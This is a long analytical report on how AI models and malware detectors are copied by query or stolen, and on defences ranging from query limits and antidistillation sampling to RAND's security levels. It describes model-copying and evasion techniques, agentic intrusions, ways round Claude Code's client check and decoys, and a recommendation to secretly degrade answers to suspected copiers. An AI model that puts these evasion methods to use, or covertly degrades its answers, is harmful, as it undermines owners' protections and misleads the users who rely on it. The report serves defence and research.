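The price was high by Fxmsp's standards. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Kazakhstan, known as “fxmsp,” charged with computer fraud*, the group typically charged from a couple of thousand dollars to, in some cases, over $100,000 for access to a company's network. Many buyers paid through a broker, who held the money while they tested the access. The criminal charges cover conduct up to December 2018, before the antivirus offer. The most serious carries a sentence of up to 20 years.

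The $300,000 asking price is tiny compared with the cost of developing an antivirus product, probably because few buyers could use the material safely. An established vendor would risk its business by putting stolen code in its product, and couldn't sue if the seller had lied or sold the same files to someone else. Because the purchase would be cheap, a rival's decision would depend almost entirely on the penalty and its chance of getting caught. A state would worry less about a lawsuit and could buy through a middleman, so it is a more plausible customer. However, the asking price doesn't show that there was any customer, whether a state or a rival.

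### What spies have looked for

AI companies now behave as if states are trying to steal from them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 24 November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. The report also said that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for roles that involve watching its own staff, and that Meta kept other employees out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

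These precautions show that the companies take the threat seriously, but they don't show what the spies want. Anthropic is a little more specific in the filing for its stock market listing, where it reports that people have sought jobs there under false identities and warns that states and competitors could put pressure on employees. But some of the false applicants may have wanted only a salary, and companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk in such filings.

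Several recent cases involved watching people. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was charged with secretly installing a recording device in a meeting room. In November, US prosecutors accused a Russian man of spying on employees of Palantir, which makes software for the military and intelligence agencies. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) reports that the man allegedly tried to photograph employees' screens in coffee shops, followed some of them home, and kept notes on their strengths and weaknesses.

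A recording or a photographed screen can reveal plans, alerts and names, but not a large model's weights. A spy could have used the notes on employees to recruit someone with access to the files. Logins are useful for both watching and copying. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a group that impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Those experts probably had information about policy and few, if any, model files.

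The security company CrowdStrike estimates that China-linked groups carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions on technology companies (Lagonsin, 2026, *China-linked hackers target tech firms for AI secrets*). Lagonsin says the attackers were seeking AI-related assets and intellectual property, which is evidence that states want the technology itself. However, the percentage covers all such intrusions, so it doesn't show how many targeted AI, and CrowdStrike has a commercial interest because it sells protection against them. For defensive products, the 2015 break-in at Kaspersky is better evidence, because the intruders clearly wanted the company's detection technology.

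State-linked groups have been getting results with tools that anyone can download. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, describes a July attack on Taiwan's government that used a system built from two open-source agent frameworks. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company that analysed the attack could not tell which model the agents used. Lee also cites a Taiwanese security company's finding that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and other open models.

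*Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar use of Artex, an AI tool for penetration testing (the practice attacks that companies normally commission to check their defences). Lee argues that using Chinese models also makes attackers harder to trace, because the models' developers don't report misuse as American companies do. If that is right, free models offer a state some of the secrecy it might otherwise seek by stealing a closed model and running it on its own computers. But the attackers in Taiwan could not have learned from a free model which of their 85 break-ins the defenders had noticed.

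## What makes copying by query harder, and at what cost?

Someone who copies a model by query needs many answers, each useful for training the copy. The model's owner can include less information in each answer, limit how many answers a customer gets, watch for suspicious patterns, or change the answers so that a copy trained on them works badly or is easy to recognise. Each of these defences also affects honest customers, and most work only when the model runs on the owner's servers.

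### Putting less into each answer

The easiest defence is to hide the detector's score, which forces an attacker to copy from labels alone and takes far more queries. A vendor can also round the score. If the imaginary email detector with two features rounded its scores to one decimal place, the first email would score 0.0, which has no finite logit, and three queries would no longer be enough to work out the weights.

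Language-model companies already withhold most word probabilities, and they can also remove other features that make copying easier. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic removed prefill, which let customers write the first words of the model's reply (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026).

Security teams use scores to decide which alerts to examine first. An analyst who sees an agent's full reasoning can also notice that it checked the wrong account, a detail that a short summary may leave out.

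### Query limits

A limit stops some kinds of copying much better than others. The table assumes a limit of 1,000 queries per account per day.

| Copying job | Queries | Time with one account | Accounts needed to finish in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate of an antivirus product (Rigaki and Garcia) | 4,000 | 4 days | 1 |
| Student model trained on GPT-5.4 mini (Zhang and colleagues) | 10,000 | 10 days | 2 |
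| Map of one product's decisive bytes (Yang and colleagues) | About 8 million | 22 years | 1,143 |
| MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude | 13 million | 36 years | 1,858 |

The limit would stop someone with one account from completing the two largest jobs, but not someone with thousands of accounts. The fraudulent accounts Anthropic counted averaged roughly 670 exchanges each over the whole campaign, so the average account would never have reached the limit.

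Query limits fail almost completely when the product runs offline. An antivirus program could count its own scans, but someone copying the detector can reset the count by restoring the computer from a backup. The limit would also have to be very high, because a full scan of an ordinary computer can cover hundreds of thousands of files. A vendor can move part of the detector to its own servers and count queries there, but customers then lose that part of their protection whenever they are offline.

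### Linking accounts that act together

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that American AI companies detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and limit the damage. It also recommends altering the answers given to suspected copiers, and sharing intelligence so that model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access can recognise a campaign spread across all of them.

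The agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. Comparing accounts can reveal a campaign that isn't visible in any single account. In the July operation against OpenAI, for example, the average user sent only a few matching prompts.

Copiers have adapted to this kind of monitoring. According to the agencies, they use resellers that automatically hide details about the user, and their software switches to another route when a company blocks one. Companies can make this evasion harder by sharing intelligence, but doing so involves exchanging information about their customers. Even a security team's prompt can contain the names of machines and details of a live intrusion.

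A company can also check which program is sending the requests. In the leaked source code of Claude Code, alex000kim found that the program could attach a computed value to each request, showing that it came from a genuine copy. This makes it harder for unauthorised programs to use Anthropic's subscriptions, but it also keeps out honest customers who prefer other software. Alex000kim found several ways to turn the check off and doubted that it would stop a determined developer for long.

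Honest customers can behave like the copiers this monitoring is meant to catch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes the common copying methods and notes that each has harmless uses. For example, companies ask models to grade answers when they test their own products. A security team that has just bought a triage agent may send it a year's backlog of alerts on the first day, which is the pattern the agencies recommend watching for.

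### Ninety-nine honest accounts for each copier

Suppose 100 of a company's million accounts are copying its model. If a monitor flags all 100 and also 1% of the honest accounts, it flags 10,099 accounts in total, of which 9,999, or 99%, are honest.

| Share of honest accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Copiers flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 100 | 99% |
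| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Even if a monitor wrongly flagged only one honest account in 10,000, half the accounts it flagged would be honest. A second check could help. If it flagged 1% of honest accounts and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, both would flag only about 100 honest accounts. But their mistakes would probably be related, since one large backlog of alerts could set off both.

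The result also depends on how common copying is. If copiers held 20,000 of the million accounts, about the size of the reseller network that Anthropic described, the original monitor would flag 9,800 honest accounts and 20,000 copiers, so most flagged accounts would be copiers. A company rarely knows how many of its accounts are copying, so a flag is better used to prompt a closer look at an account than to punish it automatically.

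### Remembering earlier queries

Someone trying to get malware past a detector often submits a file, changes it slightly and submits it again. Stateful detection records queries and looks for such a series. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) presents the first stateful detection system for malware detectors.

MalProtect keeps the last 10,000 queries and compares each new file with them. It measures how many features separate the file from the most similar earlier one and how many the two share. Shared features matter because an attacker can add harmless features to make each version look different, but must keep the ones that do the damage. MalProtect also checks whether the file has unusually many features, and how well they can be reproduced by an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary examples and so tends to do badly on unusual ones. A small model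 combines all these scores to predict whether an attack is under way. If it predicts one, MalProtect returns "malware" regardless of the detector's result.

Rashid and Such tested it against an attacker who had the detectors' training data. Evasion is the average share of the malware that ultimately went undetected.

| Test collection | Highest evasion without MalProtect | Evasion with MalProtect | Queries before it noticed |
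|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (Android) | 84% | 13% | About 6 |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 5% | About 6 |
| DREBIN (Android) | 91% | 6% | About 2 |

An attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked did little better in tests on the two Android collections. The false positive rate stayed close to that of the detector alone. MalProtect ignores which account sent a query, because an attacker can use many accounts.

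The memory of 10,000 queries is a serious limit for a large service. A vendor that receives a million files a day would fill it in about 14 minutes, and an attacker who waited longer than that between submissions would never have two versions in memory together. The vendor could store more queries, but the checking time grew in proportion to the number stored and was already up to 0.4 to 0.6 seconds at 10,000. At that rate, checking each file against a million queries would take 40 to 60 seconds, although Rashid and Such expect faster hardware and distributed computing to reduce the delay considerably.

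MalProtect also protects better against evasion than against copying. AVHunter's search would probably trigger MalProtect, because it submits dozens of altered versions of the same malware. Someone training a surrogate on thousands of unrelated, unaltered files would submit no such series, and their queries wouldn't look unusual. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and Zheng, 2025) points out that most defences against copying assume a copier's queries do look unusual.

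Later work has concentrated on false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that comparing a new query with earlier ones individually flags honest users whose queries are similar, and misses attackers who make each change just large enough to avoid a match. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a check on the order of the model's answers. An attacker chooses each query according to how the model scored the last one, whereas a security camera sends many similar pictures regardless of the scores.

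Lee and colleagues use similarity to find suspicious series of queries, then keep only those in which the model's scores are related over time. Their system caught up to 100% of attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for earlier systems. The tests used image classifiers, so they don't show how well the method would work on malware. The second step could still suit security teams, because a phishing campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical emails that nobody is adjusting in response to the detector. With a false positive rate of 6%, a person would still need to review what the system flags.

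### Different detectors for different customers

Yang and colleagues suggest that a vendor could keep several independent sets of detection patterns and choose among them at random. Malware altered to avoid one set might still match another, making one copy of the product less useful against other customers. Proofpoint's second engine already did something similar by scoring mail separately for each recipient.

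Yang and colleagues did not test this. Its value would depend on how the vendor did it. If the product contained every set and chose one for each scan, a copier could scan the same file repeatedly until all the sets had been used, or read them from the computer's memory. If each customer received only one set, the copier would need several licences. The vendor would have to build and test every set, and customers with weaker sets would be less safe.

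Updating the patterns more often is simpler, but the increase would have to be large, because months of normal updates did little to stop the altered malware in the AVHunter experiment. More frequent updates also leave less time to check that a new pattern doesn't flag harmless software.

### Answers that make a bad teacher

A company can also change its answers so that they stay useful to readers but harm a student model trained on them. Some defences alter every answer, and others only the answers to suspicious queries (*D-ADD* (2025) reviews both kinds). The selective approach spares most honest customers but requires the company to identify the copiers, which *T2S* (2026) calls challenging in practice.

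Antidistillation sampling alters every answer a model gives so that a "student" model trained on those answers performs worse. As the original model, the "teacher", chooses each word, the method uses a small model in place of the student to estimate which words would make the student worse, and makes those words more likely. In the original tests, it cut a student's accuracy by about 40%, but also cut the teacher's by 20%.

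Libon and colleagues showed that much of this protection disappears if the copier makes a little effort. They used the same 5,231 school mathematics problems, teacher and student as the original tests. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and deleting these made the student much more accurate. Asking again when an answer was wrong also helped. With twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost all its lost accuracy at the three weakest settings of the defence. Using prefill to start every answer with the word "First" raised accuracy by about another five percentage points. With enough queries, the student then recovered almost completely at every setting tested that kept the teacher at least 70% accurate.

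The defence also undermines query limits, because honest customers who get more wrong answers have to ask more often, so the company has to allow more queries. Libon and colleagues calculated how many queries an honest customer would need to get correct answers and gave the copier the same number. At the defence's stronger settings, that was enough to recover the model almost completely.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from having a second language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning. The rewritten reasoning keeps the meaning and the correct answer but is less useful for training. This reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger reductions for stronger students, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved.

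However, Libon and colleagues list this among the defences that researchers have tested only against copiers who train on the answers exactly as received. A more careful copier might notice the changes, since altered reasoning tends to contain visible artefacts, according to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026). The copier could also keep the correct answers, discard the reasoning and have another model write new reasoning, much as Zhang and colleagues did when companies hid their models' reasoning. Researchers have not tested whether that would restore most of the lost accuracy.

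### Decoy tools in Claude Code

Claude Code's leaked source contained two defences of this kind. In the first, the program requests that Anthropic's server add descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. If someone records the traffic and trains another model on it, that model may learn to call the fake tools along with the real ones. In the second, the server summarises the text the model writes between tool calls and sends only the summary. A signature attached to the summary lets the server restore the original text later in the conversation.

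Alex000kim thought a serious copier could get around both the decoy tools and the summaries after about an hour with the source code. The decoys appeared only if the user's program requested them, so a copier could avoid them by removing that request, and they never applied to people who reached Claude through another company's service. A copier who had already recorded decoys could filter them out by comparing tool lists from many sessions, or by keeping only the tools that had returned results. Summaries are harder to clean up because they leave out the original text, though a copier could have another model fill in the reasoning.

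Libon and colleagues cite the two mechanisms as examples of defences in deployed products. The code only partly supports this, because Anthropic could switch the decoys on and off remotely, and only its own employees received the summaries at the time of the leak. Alex000kim concluded that the real protection was "probably legal, not technical".

In a programming tool, a decoy probably affects honest users little, mainly by giving the model some extra text to read. A decoy in a security agent would need more care, because a model that tried to isolate an infected laptop with a tool that didn't exist would lose time during an attack.

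### When the suspect is under attack

The second action in the advisory is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies want companies to do this without telling the user, and describes the targeted requests as "high-confidence". The difference between "suspected" and "high-confidence" is important when 99 out of 100 flagged accounts may be honest.

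Secretly worsening a model's answers could hide a real attack from a security team, which is more serious than the time wasted by a bad answer to a mathematics problem. Suppose a hospital receives a wave of phishing emails and its triage agent checks several thousand of them in an hour. So many similar requests make the account look as if it belongs to someone copying the model, and the model's developer starts altering its answers. The hospital would then get its least reliable advice during the attack. If the altered answers labelled some phishing emails "harmless", and the hospital's analysts were misled as often as those in Bono's experiment, they would miss about 29 more of every 100 such emails than they would without the agent.

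Mistakenly suspecting one account of copying could also affect many organisations at once. A security vendor may send all its customers' alerts to a language model through a single account, whose normal use would be heavy and repetitive.

Copiers are also more likely than honest customers to notice the change. The agencies say that copiers use sophisticated tests to detect countermeasures. Copiers can do this by including questions whose answers they already know. The hospital trusts the product, so it has no reason to test it this way.

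MalProtect's approach is safer because its false answer is always "malware", so a mistake causes a false alarm rather than a missed attack. The false alarm may still stop a customer's legitimate software from working, and an attacker can detect the trick by submitting a file known to be harmless. Other safer options are to leave the verdict alone and withhold only the detailed reasoning, or to openly slow the account down and ask who is behind it. An open restriction alerts a real copier, but it also lets a wrongly suspected customer, such as a hospital, know to rely on something else.

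### Marks that pass to the copy

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that can show where they came from. In one common design, the developer uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into "green" and "red" lists, which change as the text goes on, and makes the model slightly more likely to use green words. If half the words in ordinary text are green, a 200-word passage will contain about 100 of them. Fewer than one in 50,000 such passages would contain 130 or more by chance.

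A student trained on marked answers picks up a weaker version of the same preference, which *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses as evidence of copying. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained students on 40,000 passages from each of two marked teachers. Its test detected the mark in 79.2% of texts from one teacher's student and 81.1% from the other's. It wrongly flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from students whose teachers had no mark. A single text is therefore weak evidence, but many together could make a strong case.

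Ma and colleagues instead rewrite the reasoning so that a student model trained on it responds to a chosen trigger in a chosen way. The owner can then test a suspected copy by querying it with the trigger. Ma and colleagues report that a few queries were enough to identify a copy, with almost no false alarms.

A stronger watermark can make the text worse. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier evaluation had understated the loss of quality in open-ended writing, and that weakening the mark made it harder to detect. It proposes changing a word only when the model rates another almost as highly, and detecting the mark by combining faint evidence from many answers. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off in robots. A well-hidden mark disappeared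 almost entirely when a student model copied the robot's actions, while a more regular pattern survived better.

Security output is harder to watermark than ordinary prose. A search query or command usually has to be exact, so the model can't freely swap one word for another. A detector that outputs only "malicious" or "harmless" has no wording to change, so its owner would have to plant wrong answers for certain files. An attacker who discovered one that made malware look harmless could use it to evade the detector.

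Even a reliable watermark is useful only if the owner can examine the copy or something it produced. The test in *TextSeal* (2026) feeds the copy's training text back into it and examines its predictions, so the owner needs the model itself. Other tests require the copy's published text or a chance to ask it questions. A rival that sells its copy provides at least one of these, but a spy agency that uses a copied detector to test malware in a closed laboratory provides none, and the owner may never learn that the copy exists.

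## What protects stored models and workflows from theft?

Hiding scores and limiting queries won't stop someone who steals the files. The weights of a large language model are the easiest of those files to guard, because they are slow to transfer and few people need a copy. Someone can copy a small detector or a playbook in a fraction of a second, or memorise an agent's instructions. Protecting these depends mostly on how many people and machines have them.

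### RAND's two frameworks

RAND, an American research organisation, set out a widely used scale for this kind of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It also sorts attackers into five grades and describes a security level that should withstand each one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, keeping all 38 routes and adding six.

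| Grade and level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Typical protection for know-how at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten people, several months; an insider has less money but more access | Up to $1 million | Formal divisions between teams; monitoring of staff behaviour |
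| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state group | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each division; shielded rooms |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings; no remote work |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND is less confident about level 5, the top of the scale. It says level 4 should "likely" stop most attacks of the corresponding grade, but that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

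The six new routes reflect how know-how differs from a file. They include former employees, friendly conversations that draw out secrets, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. None of these would get a thief a terabyte of weights, but any of them could reveal how a good harness divides up its work.

### How much rests on expert judgement

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND listed an attack route if its researchers found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts also estimated how feasible the routes were for each grade of attacker, and RAND averaged their answers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so some averages may reflect very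 few opinions.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. Only one specialised in AI research. Each expert judged whether an attack was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows that many experts thought an attack possible, not that it is easy. The researchers scored the defences in a similar way and adjusted the levels where the two sets of scores didn't match.

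Neither study tested organisations at each level against real attackers, so a rating of 3 is an informed prediction about which attackers it would keep out. Predictions are more reliable for the lower levels, as the experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the physical protections needed against states. Some experts from ordinary cyber security doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential.

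### Is a playbook an "insight"?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses and prompting methods as insights, so their framework covers the design of a triage agent and much of its instructions. Their definition excludes weights and raw data, so it leaves out detectors, labelled malware and case records. A playbook is a borderline case because it improves the response to an incident, but improves the AI system only when an agent carries it out.

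Playbooks are hard to protect for most of the same reasons as insights. They are short, many people need to read them, and the same steps exist in documents, on screens and in analysts' memories. They differ from insights mainly in who could use a stolen copy. A good harness design would work at almost any company, but a playbook full of one hospital's server names is useful mainly to someone attacking that hospital. A security team can therefore use RAND's protections for know-how, but it has to decide for itself which attackers would want each playbook.

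### Twenty-two hours or four milliseconds

The time needed to send a file over a network is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

The table assumes a connection of 100 megabits per second, with nothing else slowing the transfer.

| Item | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours |
| Training data described by Joyce and colleagues | 27 gigabytes | 36 minutes |
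| Language model with nine billion weights | 18 gigabytes | 24 minutes |
| Source map that exposed Claude Code | 59.8 megabytes | 4.8 seconds |
| Malware detector | 5 megabytes | 0.4 seconds |
| Playbook | 50 kilobytes | 4 milliseconds |

RAND gave size as one reason to concentrate on protecting weights. The largest models already took up terabytes in 2024, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. Most people who use the weights also never need to read them in full, so a company can put them behind an interface that returns only the model's answers. A description of the model's structure is much harder to contain, because an engineer can remember it.

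A company can make large weights even slower to steal by limiting how much data the servers holding them may send out. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Suppose a company's servers send out a million two-kilobyte answers a day, or two gigabytes in total, and the company sets the daily limit at four gigabytes to allow for busy days. An intruder could then send out two gigabytes a day without exceeding the limit, and would need 500 days to copy a one-terabyte model. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 would reduce this to 125 days, though the copy would probably work slightly less well.

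The same limit does not protect the rest of the workflow. The five-megabyte detector would use 0.25% of one day's spare allowance, and a full day's allowance would fit 40,000 playbooks. To make stealing the detector take 500 days as well, the company would have to cut the spare allowance to ten kilobytes a day, or about five answers, and any slightly busier day would then shut down the service.

Even for large models, a limit covers only the network where it is applied. Someone inside the building could carry out a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive, and an administrator who can raise the limit can also evade it. A limit also does not protect a detector that the vendor has already installed on its customers' computers.

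### Who can open what

RAND's level 2 requires a company to keep every copy of its model weights on servers and none on laptops, which removes many routes for theft. Companies can't easily do the same with know-how, because engineers need code and documents on the machines they work on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend role-based permissions at level 2. Level 3 adds administrator rights granted only for as long as a task requires, and level 4 requires two people, or a team, for access to the most sensitive material.

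This last measure is a form of separation of duties, which means nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. An engineer who asks to copy a model's weights can't approve the request, and the person who approves it can't raise the limit on outgoing data. A thief with one stolen login then needs a second login or an accomplice.

Strict rules are better suited to model weights than to playbooks. Level 5 restrictions allow no exceptions, even when systems are down. But a team responding to an intrusion may need the playbook because its systems are down, and the second person who has to approve access may be asleep. One compromise is to keep an emergency copy that any analyst on duty can open. Opening it automatically sends a message to a manager, which makes theft harder to hide but doesn't prevent it.

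AI agents can also bypass access rules by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool with broad access may reveal restricted information to someone who couldn't have opened the original file. A triage agent poses this risk because it has to read emails, login records and old cases together. The agent could answer each analyst using only that analyst's permissions, but this doesn't protect findings it produces on its own overnight and saves where the whole team can read them.

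### Dividing up what people know

The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or at a conference. Software can't do much about that, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their main defence. This means giving each person only the knowledge they need, which limits what any one person can repeat, sell or lose with a laptop.

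The paper illustrates this with an imaginary company that has a secret method for training models cheaply. A researcher on another team, Dr Chen, needs to know how the method depends on the training data. If the company has no restrictions, a colleague pastes the entire method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the method's team leader sends her only a summary of what she needs. At level 3, the company also logs the transfer, which triggers an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material before. Level 4 requires two people to approve the request, gives each team its own encryption keys, and marks Dr Chen's copy so that a leak can be traced to her. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the method, and she receives the summary on a storage device while two people supervise the handover.

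Some invented numbers show how much this can help. Suppose a company has 200 employees, and each account has a 1% chance of falling into an intruder's hands during a year. If every account opens everything, the chance that an intruder can read any particular secret is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

If the company divides its staff and secrets into eight groups of 25, an intruder who wants that secret needs an account in the right group, and the chance falls to

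1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%

Break-ins to the eight groups usually aren't independent, because one administrator's account may open all eight. Level 4 therefore gives each group its own keys and, where feasible, its own system for managing them. If the break-ins were independent, the chance of losing all eight groups' secrets would be about six in a million.

The divisions also hinder research. An engineer studying why a harness misses attacks may need to see its instructions, the labelled alerts and the model's mistakes together, as Tsegai and colleagues did. A vendor can more easily separate product development from customers' records, because engineers improving a harness rarely need details such as the name of a hospital's administrator. That separation alone would protect much of what a spy agency would want, with little effect on the engineers.

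### Suppliers and the software they provide

The experts rated attacks through third-party software as feasible for every grade of attacker, but rated tampering with hardware as much harder for amateurs and lone professionals. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend checking third-party software, testing it in a separate environment, and locking the version in use so that new releases aren't installed automatically. Level 4 adds an up-to-date list of every component in a product, which the company can use to find out quickly whether it runs one that attackers have altered.

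Pinning software to a fixed version might have protected some of the companies that ran the altered releases of Trivy. It works only if the company records a hash of the exact file, because an attacker who controls a supplier's release system may be able to put new code under an old version number. Pinning also delays security fixes, and unpatched software is one of the most common ways attackers get in. The company therefore has to review updates quickly, which is probably worth the effort for a tool that holds the credentials for its code.

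Access limits need to cover a supplier's employees as well as its software. Logins that expired after each task and worked only from approved computers could have reduced the damage when outsiders reached Mythos through a contractor's access.

### Planted markers

If these measures fail, a marker may at least show that something has leaked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe "canary traps", in which each person or group gets a slightly different version of a sensitive document. If one version appears outside the company, the differences show whose copy it was. Ten places in a playbook where the writer can choose between two harmless wordings are enough for 2¹⁰, or 1,024, distinct versions.

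Someone with two copies of a document can compare them to find the wording that marks each copy, and a language model can reword the whole document in seconds. A false fact is more likely to survive rewording than a particular phrase. For instance, a playbook might list a service account that no real program uses, with an alarm that sounds if anyone tries to log in to it. The alarm can catch an intruder who acts on the stolen playbook, even if the playbook never appears in public.

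False facts need more care in a playbook than in a training recipe, because a wrong server name could delay an analyst during an attack, while a wrong training setting wastes computing time. The false account is safer because no step in the playbook involves using it. Neither kind of marker would expose a competitor that reads a harness design and builds its own version.

### Models that stay encrypted in use

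A company can encrypt a model's weights in storage and while they cross a network, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing hardware is designed to protect them at that stage. The processor decrypts data only within itself and encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so the server's administrators and any malware on it should see only scrambled data. To get the key, the processor sends the owner of the weights an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The owner checks the signature and releases the key only if it recognises the program.

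Researchers with physical access to the server have broken this protection with inexpensive equipment. In autumn 2025, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, an attack on Intel and AMD processors that uses a $50 circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. In October, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which works on newer memory and needs less than $1,000 of equipment. The processors it targets always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so someone who records the encrypted traffic can look for repetitions and work out what they represent.

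TEE.fail used this to recover the keys that sign attestations. A thief with one of these keys could run an ordinary program, present it as a protected one, and receive the decryption key for the weights. Forged attestations also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI models on its graphics processors.

Both attacks require someone to open the server and attach a device, and Intel and AMD say their protections are not meant to cover that. StackWarp, an attack that researchers at Germany's CISPA centre published in January 2026, needs no extra equipment. It uses a flaw in AMD processors that lets someone who already controls the server's main software interfere with a protected program. AMD has issued a fix.

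Confidential computing is still useful in a guarded data centre, where an intruder is more likely to have a stolen login than physical access to the hardware. It offers much less protection for a detector running on a computer that the attacker owns. It also can't stop an authorised program from giving the data away, as when the harness answers a question by printing its own instructions.

### At or just below level 3

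On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale for model weights, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3 and were well below the level they would need against China.

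Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but outsiders can miss weaknesses as well as protections, so the true level could be higher or lower than the rating. Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not verify the report. OpenAI does not appear to have disputed the rating publicly.

Anthropic's own account supports much of the report. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with previously unknown exploits were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no leading developer met that standard. Excluding state attackers would rule out level 4. Excluding insiders may also rule out level 3, because RAND's third grade of attacker includes a senior member of a company's research team, but that depends on what Anthropic means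 by "sophisticated".

The rating is also less surprising than the headlines suggest, since *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, had already described the security of leading AI companies as broadly equivalent to level 3. The rating concerns model weights, so readers can infer little from it about how well either company protects its harness code, or about the vendors and security teams that build on its models.

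*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks it would help to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access. These measures could slow the companies' work on new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

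### What could a smaller vendor afford?

If two of the richest AI companies are around level 3, a security vendor with 50 employees is unlikely to reach level 4. Some of the cheapest measures address some of the most likely attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, incorrect settings and former employees' access, mostly because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes. The last column of the table is an estimate.

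| Measure | RAND level | Burden on a vendor with 50 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Close accounts on the day an employee leaves | 2 | A checklist and about an hour each time |
| Open each code repository only to the team that uses it | 2 | A few days to set up, then occasional delays |
| Check outside software and fix its versions | 3 | Part of an engineer's time every week |
| Mark copies of sensitive documents | 4 | A day or two |
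| Give each division separate keys and its own key system | 4 | Specialist staff |
| Work only in isolated, shielded buildings | 5 | Unaffordable |

The levels are a poor guide to which measures to buy first. Document markers, for example, belong to level 4 but cost less than some measures at level 3. RAND does not rank the measures within a level, and it accepts that a company may choose different levels for its weights and its know-how. A vendor that rents its language model or uses an unmodified open-weight model has no weights worth protecting, so it could spend the money on protecting its labelled data, harness and customer records instead.

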